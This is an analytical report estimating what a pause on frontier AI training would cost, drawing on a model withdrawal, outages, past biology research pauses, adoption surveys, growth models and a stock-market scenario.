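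The suspension of Fable 5 had no detectable effect on how often programmers' pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) were accepted. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to less than 1% during it, when about three-quarters named Opus 4.8.

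On SWE-Bench Pro, a test made from real programming problems, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. In real projects, the share of pull requests accepted within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. Hua also looked at programmers who switched to a newer Claude model during 2026. Across five such upgrades, the acceptance rate fell by 0.9 points, which was also not statistically significant.

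The acceptance rate had little room to improve, because programmers were already getting about 93% of their pull requests accepted before Fable 5 appeared. In a sample of 2,019, they had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves. Acceptance therefore shows that a programmer considered the work finished, but it is weak evidence of the work's quality or how long it took. A better model might have saved hours without changing the acceptance rate. Hua's data for the suspension couldn't give a reliable estimate of its effect on the number of pull requests accepted each week.

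Hua thinks the effect was small mainly because programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. If so, a short pause on new models would affect them little. But three days was hardly enough time to discover what Fable 5 could do and reorganise their work around it. Once it returned, programmers named it in only 27% of their pull requests.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an informal blog post, provides some evidence of where users went. It tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share of the Chinese developer Z.ai rose to 6.7%. The post gives Z.ai's earlier share as zero, but its own daily counts imply nearly 2%.

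The effect of the withdrawal is hard to isolate because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and customers might have moved to it anyway. Anthropic had also held only 19.1% of the traffic in the week before Fable 5 came out, so part of the fall was the end of a brief launch boost. Still, the episode suggests how quickly a rival can attract customers when one country restrains its own company.

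Accidental outages offer a different kind of evidence. *AIDA* (2026) examines how the activity of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain, changed during 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies. During hours when OpenAI's services were disrupted, developers launched new trading programs at a rate 32% below normal, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 52% below normal. Across all the companies' outages, existing programs traded at a rate 1% below normal.

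People built fewer new things when their AI tools failed, while the things they had already built kept working. After an outage, launches rose to about twice the normal rate over a period as long as the outage itself, though this estimate is imprecise. Much of the work was apparently delayed by hours rather than lost. A pause of several years would give people much less chance to catch up.

### Two research pauses in biology

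Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Virologists use it to learn which changes could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, but an altered virus could escape from the laboratory. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It also asked scientists already doing this work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.

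The pause also covered some research that few people considered dangerous. Ordinary mice don't readily catch MERS, so scientists adapt the virus or the mice to test vaccines and drugs. Adapting the virus to mice can count as making it more infectious, even if people are no more likely to catch it. The government later exempted some projects after reviewing them. A research-only pause for AI would be similarly hard to write without covering low-risk work.

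Funding became available again in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic virus. Some of the stopped influenza work resumed after that review. The pause ended when a new safety procedure was ready, much as supporters of an AI pause propose. Its overall effect is harder to establish, because there seems to be no good estimate of how much research moved abroad or how many discoveries it delayed, and nobody can observe the laboratory accidents it may have prevented.

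The limits on research with embryonic stem cells left a clearer record. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells kept growing in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with other money. Furman, Murray and Stern note in an early draft of *Growing Stem Cells* that the decision also allowed federal funding for this field for the first time.

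Furman and colleagues used citation records to estimate how US research would have developed without the policy. In the version published in 2012, they estimated that American output was 35 to 40% below that level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The recovery depended on scientists at elite American institutions and on those who worked with foreign partners.

When the US government limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, states, companies and charities provided money instead. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the federal policy had increased funding for the field worldwide. That is possible, but the amount raised after the policy doesn't show how much people would have given without it.

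The policy also created costs that had little to do with its ethical purpose. Laboratories studying newer lines had to keep that work separate from anything paid for with federal money, which sometimes meant buying a second set of equipment. Rich universities could manage this more easily than small ones. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, and how long it lasted may worry people who fear that a temporary AI pause would become permanent.

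### How far these cases apply to a frontier pause

In almost every past ban or pause, the people affected had alternatives. Italian programmers had Copilot, Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8, and stem-cell scientists had private funding and foreign colleagues. If all the leading developers took part in a general pause, nobody could get a stronger model by switching companies or countries.

Missed improvements would also accumulate during a longer pause. Anthropic published its technical report on Opus 4.8 12 days before it released Fable 5, so losing the newer model set users back less than two weeks in releases. A three-year pause would deprive people of models that might do entirely different kinds of work, so multiplying the effect of a 19-day withdrawal to match its length would be meaningless. The laboratories' own training pauses in 2026 did affect future models, but they were brief, and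 no published study has measured their effect on the economy.

A successful worldwide pause would be harder to study than any of these cases. Economists could compare Italy with France because ChatGPT still worked in France, and Hua could follow programmers who had never used Fable 5. If every country stopped frontier training at once, there would be no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Researchers could still compare industries that depend more on new models with those that depend less, but to estimate the total loss, they would have to estimate how AI would have progressed without the pause.

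## What would keep growing if frontier models stood still

If nobody trained a model better than today's best, but people could still run existing models, fine-tune them and build them into products, AI would keep raising output for some time. Most companies have barely begun to use the models they can already buy. But each source of growth has a limit, and some would run out much sooner than others.

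The amount of fine-tuning allowed also matters. In one informal version of this thought experiment, each team may use up to 1% of a model's original training compute to update it each year. Based on William Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, that would mean at least 1,000 chips running for four to six months. A hospital could adapt a model to its own records with far less compute.

### More firms adopting AI

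Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which tracks a Census Bureau survey, reports that 24.6% of American businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. At that pace, the share would reach half in about three more years.

Businesses have predicted their own adoption fairly well. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December to May, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. By autumn the actual share was slightly higher than they had expected. Older figures aren't comparable because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

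Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI, so there is less room for growth than a count of firms suggests. A chart of the October data in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that the share was 32% when larger employers were given more weight.

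Growth from AI adoption will run out first among large companies. Many of the remaining businesses are tiny, and some may never have much use for AI.

### Deeper use and redesigned work

A business counts as a user in the Census survey even if it uses AI very little. American workers spent only 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cited by The National. The bank's quarterly survey of workers shows both this share and the time workers report saving rising steadily, according to the FRED Blog.

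Some workers in most occupations also use AI, but there are few tasks for which most workers use it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share is at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks.

Spending is even more uneven. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment provider, analyses the transactions of more than 70,000 businesses. In July, its top 1% of AI spenders paid a median of $7,401 per employee per month, compared with $12 at the median business, according to TechInformed (2026). The top 10% spent only about $650, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the top 1% account for the vast majority of what AI developers earn from businesses.

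Most companies will probably never use AI as heavily as the top 1% do, though the existing models would do far more work if they did. Ramp's figures include spending on rented cloud chips, so some of the heaviest spenders may be software companies running AI for their own customers, which a chain of bakeries has no similar reason to do.

Heavier use doesn't automatically bring higher profits either. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations using AI, 44% were scaling it across the whole organisation, up from 38% a year earlier, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

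Companies that redesign their work around AI seem to get more out of it. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the most successful users had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful group had only 92 respondents, and well-managed companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. Still, redesign has a historical precedent in factories, which had electricity before their owners rearranged them around separate electric motors, according to The National.

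Workers also get better at using the same tools. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. Some of this difference may be selection, since people who get poor results are more likely to stop using Claude.

Companies could keep learning to use AI and redesigning their work around it for years without a better model. They would finish only once they had handed over every task that the model does reliably and reorganised the rest of their work. Few companies are close to that point. Among small businesses whose owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in August but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

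### When people become the bottleneck

Software development shows how a large gain on one task can become a small gain in finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. They compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers.

Commits, the changes that programmers save to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

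They attribute this to human work, which limits the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong this limit is. Let *A* be AI effort, *H* human effort and *Y* finished output. If both inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

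*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, raising *A* by 180% while *H* stays the same increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative and don't come from the paper, but the result is close to the measured rise in releases.

Because *A* is already so high, raising *H* by 10% would increase output by almost 10%. During a freeze, a software company could therefore gain more from faster reviewing and testing than from generating more code. Growth would end sooner if customers didn't want the extra software, and the app data suggest this may already be a problem.

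### Better software, cheaper inference and more data centres

Developers can make an existing model more useful by improving the software around it, for example by connecting it to a company's records or by running tests and returning the errors to the model. Anthropic's data suggest how much such feedback might help. When other software sent Claude a single request, the estimated success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In the chat product, where people can correct Claude along the way, the trend reaches 50% at tasks of about 19 hours.

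The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and people bring different tasks to the two products, so feedback may not explain all of the difference. Feedback also helps only if someone or something can spot the mistake. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether a business plan is sensible. Once developers have automated the checks that are easy to automate, the model's own errors will limit further progress.

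Inference is also getting cheaper. Ramp found that the effective price of a million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. Better chips and more efficient software could lower prices further during a freeze. So could new, smaller models that match today's best, if the rules allowed people to train them.

But a freeze might weaken competition. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports the view that a pause would protect developers' profit margins. Developers could keep prices higher if they no longer had to fear a rival releasing a better model.

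Cheaper inference would help most where cost is the obstacle. In McKinsey's survey, about one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The other organisations would still save money, but lower prices wouldn't solve their problems with training staff or redesigning work.

More people could run AI agents for longer if companies built more data centres or switched their training chips to serving customers. After a while, though, extra compute would mostly make an already affordable service cheaper. Companies might also build fewer data centres if they no longer needed them for training, and demand for AI services depends on a small number of customers. The top 1% of Ramp's customers cut their monthly AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August, although summer holidays and lower prices may explain much of this.

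### How much existing models could add to growth

In a first study, Anthropic estimated that its models, even if they never improved, could raise annual growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by 1.8 percentage points for ten years. That would roughly double the growth rate since 2019. The main inputs to the calculation are Claude's own estimates.

Anthropic used Claude to estimate how long the task in each of 100,000 conversations with users had taken, and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The median estimated time saving was 84%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks that make up each occupation, and had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time between tasks.

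To add up the savings, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that weights each improvement by its share of the economy. In simplified form, the total gain is

Σ *s* × *w* × ln(*T*₀ / *T*₁)

where *s* is an occupation's share of all wages, *w* the share of its time that goes to a task, and *T*₀ and *T*₁ the time the task takes without and with AI. Suppose AI cuts an hour's task to 12 minutes, and the task accounts for 1% of all wages. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the task adds 1.6% to productivity, or 0.16 points a year over a decade. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations count as zero.

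The 1.8-point figure is based on the assumptions that the entire economy adopts AI within ten years and that companies invest in the equipment to go with it. It excludes any effect on research and invention. Over the decade, productivity would rise to about 20% above what it would otherwise have been. After that, this source of extra growth would stop, unless existing models also helped people invent things faster.

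Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the time taken by 1,000 real software tasks. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Anthropic couldn't measure the time people spent checking or correcting Claude's answers. Earlier controlled trials mostly found smaller time savings than Anthropic's study, ranging from 14% to 56%, and sometimes found that work took longer with AI.

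In a second study, based on a million conversations from November 2025, Anthropic made two corrections. It first reduced each saving according to how often Claude succeeded at the task. It then allowed for bottlenecks within a job, such as a teacher who plans lessons faster but spends as long as before in the classroom, using an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Bottlenecks in software may be tighter still, since Demirer and colleagues found a value of 0.25, though they measured something slightly different.

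The second study doesn't independently confirm the original 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year, so Anthropic chose a stricter cut-off that reproduced its earlier result. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one treats rare tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high estimate, though it published the corrections that lower it.

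| Modelled estimate | Added growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, uncorrected | 1.8 points | Claude succeeds at every task it attempts |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures | 1.0 to 1.2 points | Savings shrink in line with the failure rate |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures and bottlenecks | 0.6 to 0.8 points | Slow tasks hold back the rest of a job |
| McKinsey's global model | 0.1 to 0.6 points | Generative AI only, from 2023 to 2040 |
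| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points | AI affects about 5% of tasks in ten years |

The McKinsey range comes from SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment don't explain, by at most 0.66% over the decade. Anthropic's uncorrected estimate for the same measure is about 1.1% a year, or roughly 11% over the decade.

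Anthropic and Acemoglu use similar formulas but reach very different answers because their inputs differ. Acemoglu expected companies to find AI profitable for few tasks within ten years, and assumed average labour-cost savings of 27%, based on experiments with early tools. The savings figure looks too low for today's coding agents. But Anthropic's assumption that every business will adopt AI for every suitable task looks too high, given how few have done so.

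Surveys of workers give a lower starting point. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, which implies a productivity gain of 1.1% across the whole workforce. The estimate covers only savings so far, and it doesn't show whether workers used the time to produce more.

### Robots and the 5% dispute

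Robots could keep existing models useful for longest. Most estimates of AI's effect on office work leave out physical labour. Current models can interpret instructions and plan a series of steps, but companies would still have to decide which machines to mass-produce, train them for particular jobs and build enough of them to bring the price down. The number of robots could therefore grow for many years even if the models didn't improve.

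In an informal online debate, one participant thought economic growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if basic AI capability stopped at its 2027 level, mainly because companies would keep adapting AI to robots. This participant expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030. Another was very sceptical of the growth forecast and confident that robots wouldn't replace that much labour by 2030, with or without a pause. Neither supported their forecast with a model.

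By Anthropic's estimate, 5% growth would be hard for the United States to reach. Adding 1.8 points to the recent productivity growth rate of 1.8% would bring it to 3.6% a year. Total hours worked would then have to grow by about 1.4% a year for output to grow by 5%. Correcting the estimate for failures and bottlenecks would widen this gap. The optimistic forecast is still possible, since models from 2027 would be stronger than those Anthropic studied. Robots could also do work that its estimate counts as zero, though they would have to contribute a great deal for growth to reach 5%.

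The design of the pause would also affect robot makers. They need data on physical movement, which they often generate in simulations that use a lot of compute. If a pause restricted the supply of chips, training robots would become more expensive. If it stopped only frontier training, robot makers might move faster at first, because they would have less reason to put off choosing a robot design in case next year's models learn new jobs more easily.

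### Are today's models too weak?

Companies may be slow to adopt AI because they haven't caught up with the models, or because the models still aren't good enough. If the models aren't good enough, companies would have less to gain from the ones they already have, so a freeze would block much more growth than the backlog of unused AI suggests.

There is some evidence for this. In Anthropic's data on requests sent by other software, Claude succeeded on around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but on roughly 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Customers presumably chose tasks they thought Claude could do, so the rate for all work of that length may be lower. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, each new generation of coding tools also brought more commits, though better software around the models may have contributed.

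Companies' spending suggests that the models' weakness isn't the only obstacle, since companies don't always choose the strongest ones available. Ramp reports that some have made cheaper models the default because they perform well enough. Frontier models' share of tokens had fallen to 45%, from a peak of 53% in August. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models. Hua's finding that programmers got about as much code accepted without Fable 5 is consistent with this.

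But this evidence comes mostly from work that companies already give to AI, so it can't show how much they would pay for a model that could handle a month-long project unsupervised. Such a model might also do an entire job without the company having to redesign the work around it. If so, a freeze would block the easiest way around the organisational problems that hold back today's models.

Adoption rose over the past year while the models were improving, and nobody has separated the effect of better models from the effect of time and familiarity. If new models persuaded many businesses to try AI, adoption would slow during a freeze. But it could speed up among businesses that have put off a large project for fear that the next model would make it obsolete.

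How much automation could grow during a freeze probably differs between jobs. Anthropic found that Claude often succeeded at reading documents and entering their contents into a database, which takes up most of a data-entry worker's day. A company that hasn't automated this work could do so during a freeze. Claude also handled half of the tasks listed for microbiologists, but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time, and reorganising office work would not change that.

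## Which economic and medical benefits would be delayed or lost

If people can keep using existing models during a pause, they miss only the benefits that need better ones. Many of these would still come, but later. Suppose better models would have raised national income by one percentage point a year for ten years, until it was 10% higher, and a pause delays this by two years. Income still ends up 10% higher, but people permanently lose the extra income they would have had in the meantime, about 20% of one year's national income in total.

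The loss is larger if AI permanently raises the economy's growth rate. If growth is 2% a year during a two-year pause instead of 5.8%, the economy ends the pause about 7% smaller than it would have been. It stays 7% smaller even if it then grows at 5.8% a year, although it reaches any given level of income only about 16 months late.

The delay can also be shorter or longer than the pause. It might be shorter if developers catch up quickly with compute that accumulated in the meantime, or longer if they have lost staff and face new rules when they start again. Some benefits would be lost rather than delayed. A treatment that arrives in 2038 can't help someone who died in 2036, and if a pause never ends, nobody gets the benefits that depended on better models.

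### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The growth rates of 2% and 5.8% come from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. The study compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people entirely, and companies can run as many agents as they have compute for.

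The two economies produce goods and services according to these equations:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of *ω* human workers. Sytsma sets *ω* between 1 and 10. If there were one agent for every human worker and each agent did one person's work, output would rise by 57% with the same machines, buildings and technology.

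The number of agents depends on how much compute the economy has. In the simulations, society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on new compute each year, and the price of compute falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, agents can help create more agents, so their number starts to grow faster than the stock of compute.

AI also affects growth through research, which raises *A*. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep improving its technology at the same rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the number of people in research still limits progress. In Agent World, AI agents also do research. Each is at least as productive as a person, and their number can grow much faster than the human population.

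Nobody knows most of the values that describe AI, and Sytsma labels some of them "pure speculation", so he ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of values. Output grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% in an economy without AI. The average gap between the two worlds was 3.8 percentage points, but a few simulations with explosive growth raised that average, and the median gap was 2.6 points.

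By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but the same few simulations pull this average up. If both economies grew at their median rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. In 2% of the simulations, Agent World ended up slightly smaller because agents were inefficient and compute was scarce.

Most of the gain also comes late, since in most simulations Agent World's lead began to widen only after 10 to 15 years. The lead became very large where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, but it was marginal where they made up less than a quarter. The largest benefits in the study therefore depend on AI doing nearly all research by the early 2040s.

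### Applying RAND's figures to a pause

Sytsma presents the gap between the two worlds as an upper limit on the economic gain, not as a forecast. It isn't an estimate of the loss from a short pause, because Tool World restricts AI for the whole 20 years, while a two-year pause would leave 18 years for agents to spread. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved the safety and control problems that supporters of a pause want time to solve.

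The economy has also moved past Tool World. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers now use agents that write code on their own, and a pause on frontier training wouldn't take these agents away. Today's agents are less capable than those in Agent World, but they do work that no AI does in Tool World, so a pause would hold the economy somewhere between the two.

Sytsma's estimate of the value of reaching takeoff one year earlier is more relevant to a short pause. If future money is discounted by 8% a year, the median value is 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the middle 90% of simulations range from 0.2 to 3.8. Discount rates of 5% and 12% give medians of 0.7 and 0.4. At the 8% rate, Sytsma calculates that each month is worth about 5% of a year's GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

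That $1.4 trillion probably overstates the monthly cost of a pause. To value an earlier takeoff, Sytsma assumes that people get each year's output one year sooner, including growth unrelated to AI, such as growth from a larger population. Applying the same method to an economy that grows by 1.8% a year without AI gives nearly 0.2 of a year's GDP, about a third of the median estimate.

The calculation also doesn't establish how far a pause would delay takeoff. It assumes that takeoff happens in a randomly chosen year and doesn't depend on anyone training a particular AI model. A one-year halt might delay takeoff by about a year if takeoff requires several more generations of AI models, but the delay could be much shorter if it mostly requires cheaper chips and factories keep making them. The estimate might also be too low, because it ignores everything after 2045.

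Even on Sytsma's assumptions, the economic gain doesn't settle the argument. He calculated that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the output lost by 2045, depending on how much a government dislikes risk. He calls this threshold "relatively modest" for a policy that might prevent human extinction.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

A newer model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers the years in which a pause might take place. The working paper, from Anthropic's research institute, describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by 2030. It assigns no probabilities to them and leaves out catastrophic risks and any rapid progress in robotics.

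Their model is useful here because it separates what AI can do from how much people use it. In simplified form, the gain in productivity is

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers, *m* the share of tasks that AI can affect, *d* the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and *a* the gain each time they use it, measured as a logarithm. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it for 40% of that work, and *a* is 0.45. Multiplying these together gives a productivity gain of 3.2%.

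A pause would mainly hold back *m* and *a*, while *d* could keep rising. As a rough illustration, suppose a pause had begun in mid-2026 and lasted until 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and they set *a* between 0.30 and 0.45, depending on the scenario. The last column of the table keeps *m* and *a* at those values but lets AI use spread as far as it does in each scenario. The two GDP columns come from the paper, and the two productivity columns come from the simplified formula.

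| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Productivity gain at full speed | Productivity gain with models from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | +1.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | +8.3% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | +32.4% | 14.4% | 2.3% |

The pause would leave people with 70% of the productivity gain in the modest scenario, 36% in the substantial one and 16% in the extreme one. The loss would therefore be small if AI was going to be an ordinary technology, but large if it was going to transform the economy. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon should also expect an economic loss from a pause.

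These percentages could be too low, because the 14% counts only tasks for which people already use AI significantly, and existing models can probably do more. They could also be too high, because fewer people might take up AI if it stopped improving. In either case, the loss would be hard to see at first, because the three scenarios barely differ until the end of 2027.

The cost would also fall unevenly. In the extreme scenario, capital owners receive 81% more income in 2030 than they would without AI, while workers as a whole receive only 0.5% more. Wages for electricians, builders and others whose work AI doesn't affect are a third higher than without AI, but total pay in office and professional jobs is 31% lower, and unemployment across the economy reaches 11.9%. A pause would delay the gains for capital owners and workers in unaffected jobs, as well as the losses for many office workers.

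Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to build up. They consider this a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways better research could speed up automation. In Sytsma's simulations, research matters far more, but mostly around 2040. Together, the two studies suggest that a pause in the late 2020s would first delay the automation of office work, and that any loss from slower research would come much later.

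### Why weak links might make a pause cheaper

Stanford economist Charles Jones expects the gains from AI to arrive slowly even if development continues at full speed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the tasks that machines can't yet do "weak links", because they limit what people can achieve with everything else. For example, a computer can solve a huge set of equations in an instant, but somebody still has to decide which equations are worth solving. Weak links help explain why people are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times more transistors on their desks.

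Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the classic example of a weak link, the space shuttle Challenger, from Jones's essay. One faulty rubber seal destroyed the shuttle in 1986, regardless of how well its other parts worked.

A simple calculation shows how much weak links matter. Suppose that machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while people carried on with all other work as before. Let *s* be the share of the economy that those tasks make up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, total output would be multiplied by

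1 / (1 − *s*)

If machines took over 2% of the economy, output would rise by only about 2%. It would double at 50%, be ten times as large at 90%, and a hundred times as large at 99%, so most of the gain would come from automating the last few tasks. Sytsma's Agent World leaves out this constraint by treating agents as perfect substitutes for people, and he accepts that growth would probably be much lower if they weren't.

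*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. The figures are preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated and when, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement".

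A permanent freeze on automation could be ruinous, given the 87% figure. But a pause on frontier training would begin to resemble the 1950 freeze only after businesses had automated everything existing models and robots could do.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts suggest that a short pause would do little economic harm. If AI continues the historical pattern, they expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075, and a two-year delay would barely change the figures. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

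Other researchers think AI will remove the weak links much sooner. Peter McCluskey, an American investor, argues in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In the fastest scenario he found in Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

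Nobody can yet tell who is right, because the disagreement is about tasks that AI can't do today. But the answer largely determines how much a pause would sacrifice. If weak links hold growth back for decades, many of the gains from better models would be delayed anyway until factories, laws and people caught up, and a two-year pause would take away little. If AI and robots could soon do almost every task, a pause just before that point would sacrifice a great deal. Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward while delaying the gains, since a criminal with a powerful model needs to break only one essential system to do great harm.

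### The financial shock

Investors could lose money long before anyone noticed slower growth, because today's share prices include the profits investors expect from future AI models. In May 2026, McCluskey estimated on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that a two-year pause would immediately cut the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 27.8%, and that the index would still be 17.6% lower a year later.

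McCluskey imagines that an international agency severely limits AI development from the start of 2028. AI progress becomes five times slower, and spending on training falls by 90%. After two years the agency relaxes the limits, but some regulation remains, and AI improves at half the speed it would have without regulation. Robotics development continues almost as before.

The effects differ greatly between industries:

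| Companies | Immediate change in value | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | −69% | −64% |
| Chip companies | −56% | −50% |
| Makers of AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| All others in the index | −12% | −1% |

Chip companies would lose sales during a pause because labs would stop buying chips for training. Switching the labs' existing chips to inference would help companies that sell AI services, but it might reduce chip sales further, because a lab with thousands of spare chips has no reason to order new ones.

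In McCluskey's model, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry falls slightly under a pause, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, instead of rising to $1.52 trillion. With less money going into AI, borrowing becomes cheaper for everyone else. He expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

McCluskey estimates that a one-year pause would lower the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. Because the length of the pause makes so little difference, much of the fall must come from something else, such as the fear that AI will never return to full speed. He tested cases in which AI later improves at 30%, 50% or 75% of its unrestricted speed, but not at 100%, so his estimate can't show how investors would react to a short pause that they firmly expected to end.

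His assumptions about full-speed development are also extreme. He assumes investors in 2028 expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, and AI revenue to reach $200 trillion, more than the whole world economy produces today. One of his results implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in value, almost 12 times the value he gives the entire index before the pause. The long-range figures clearly shouldn't be taken literally. Assuming that AI matters less to growth and depends less on new training still produces a fall of 19%, though this keeps his other assumptions.

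McCluskey discloses that he wrote the analysis partly out of concern for his investments. About a third of his wealth was in Micron, which makes memory chips. He was gradually selling some of his AI shares, and he has donated to groups preparing for a possible pause. Because these interests conflict, it is unclear which way they might bias his estimate.

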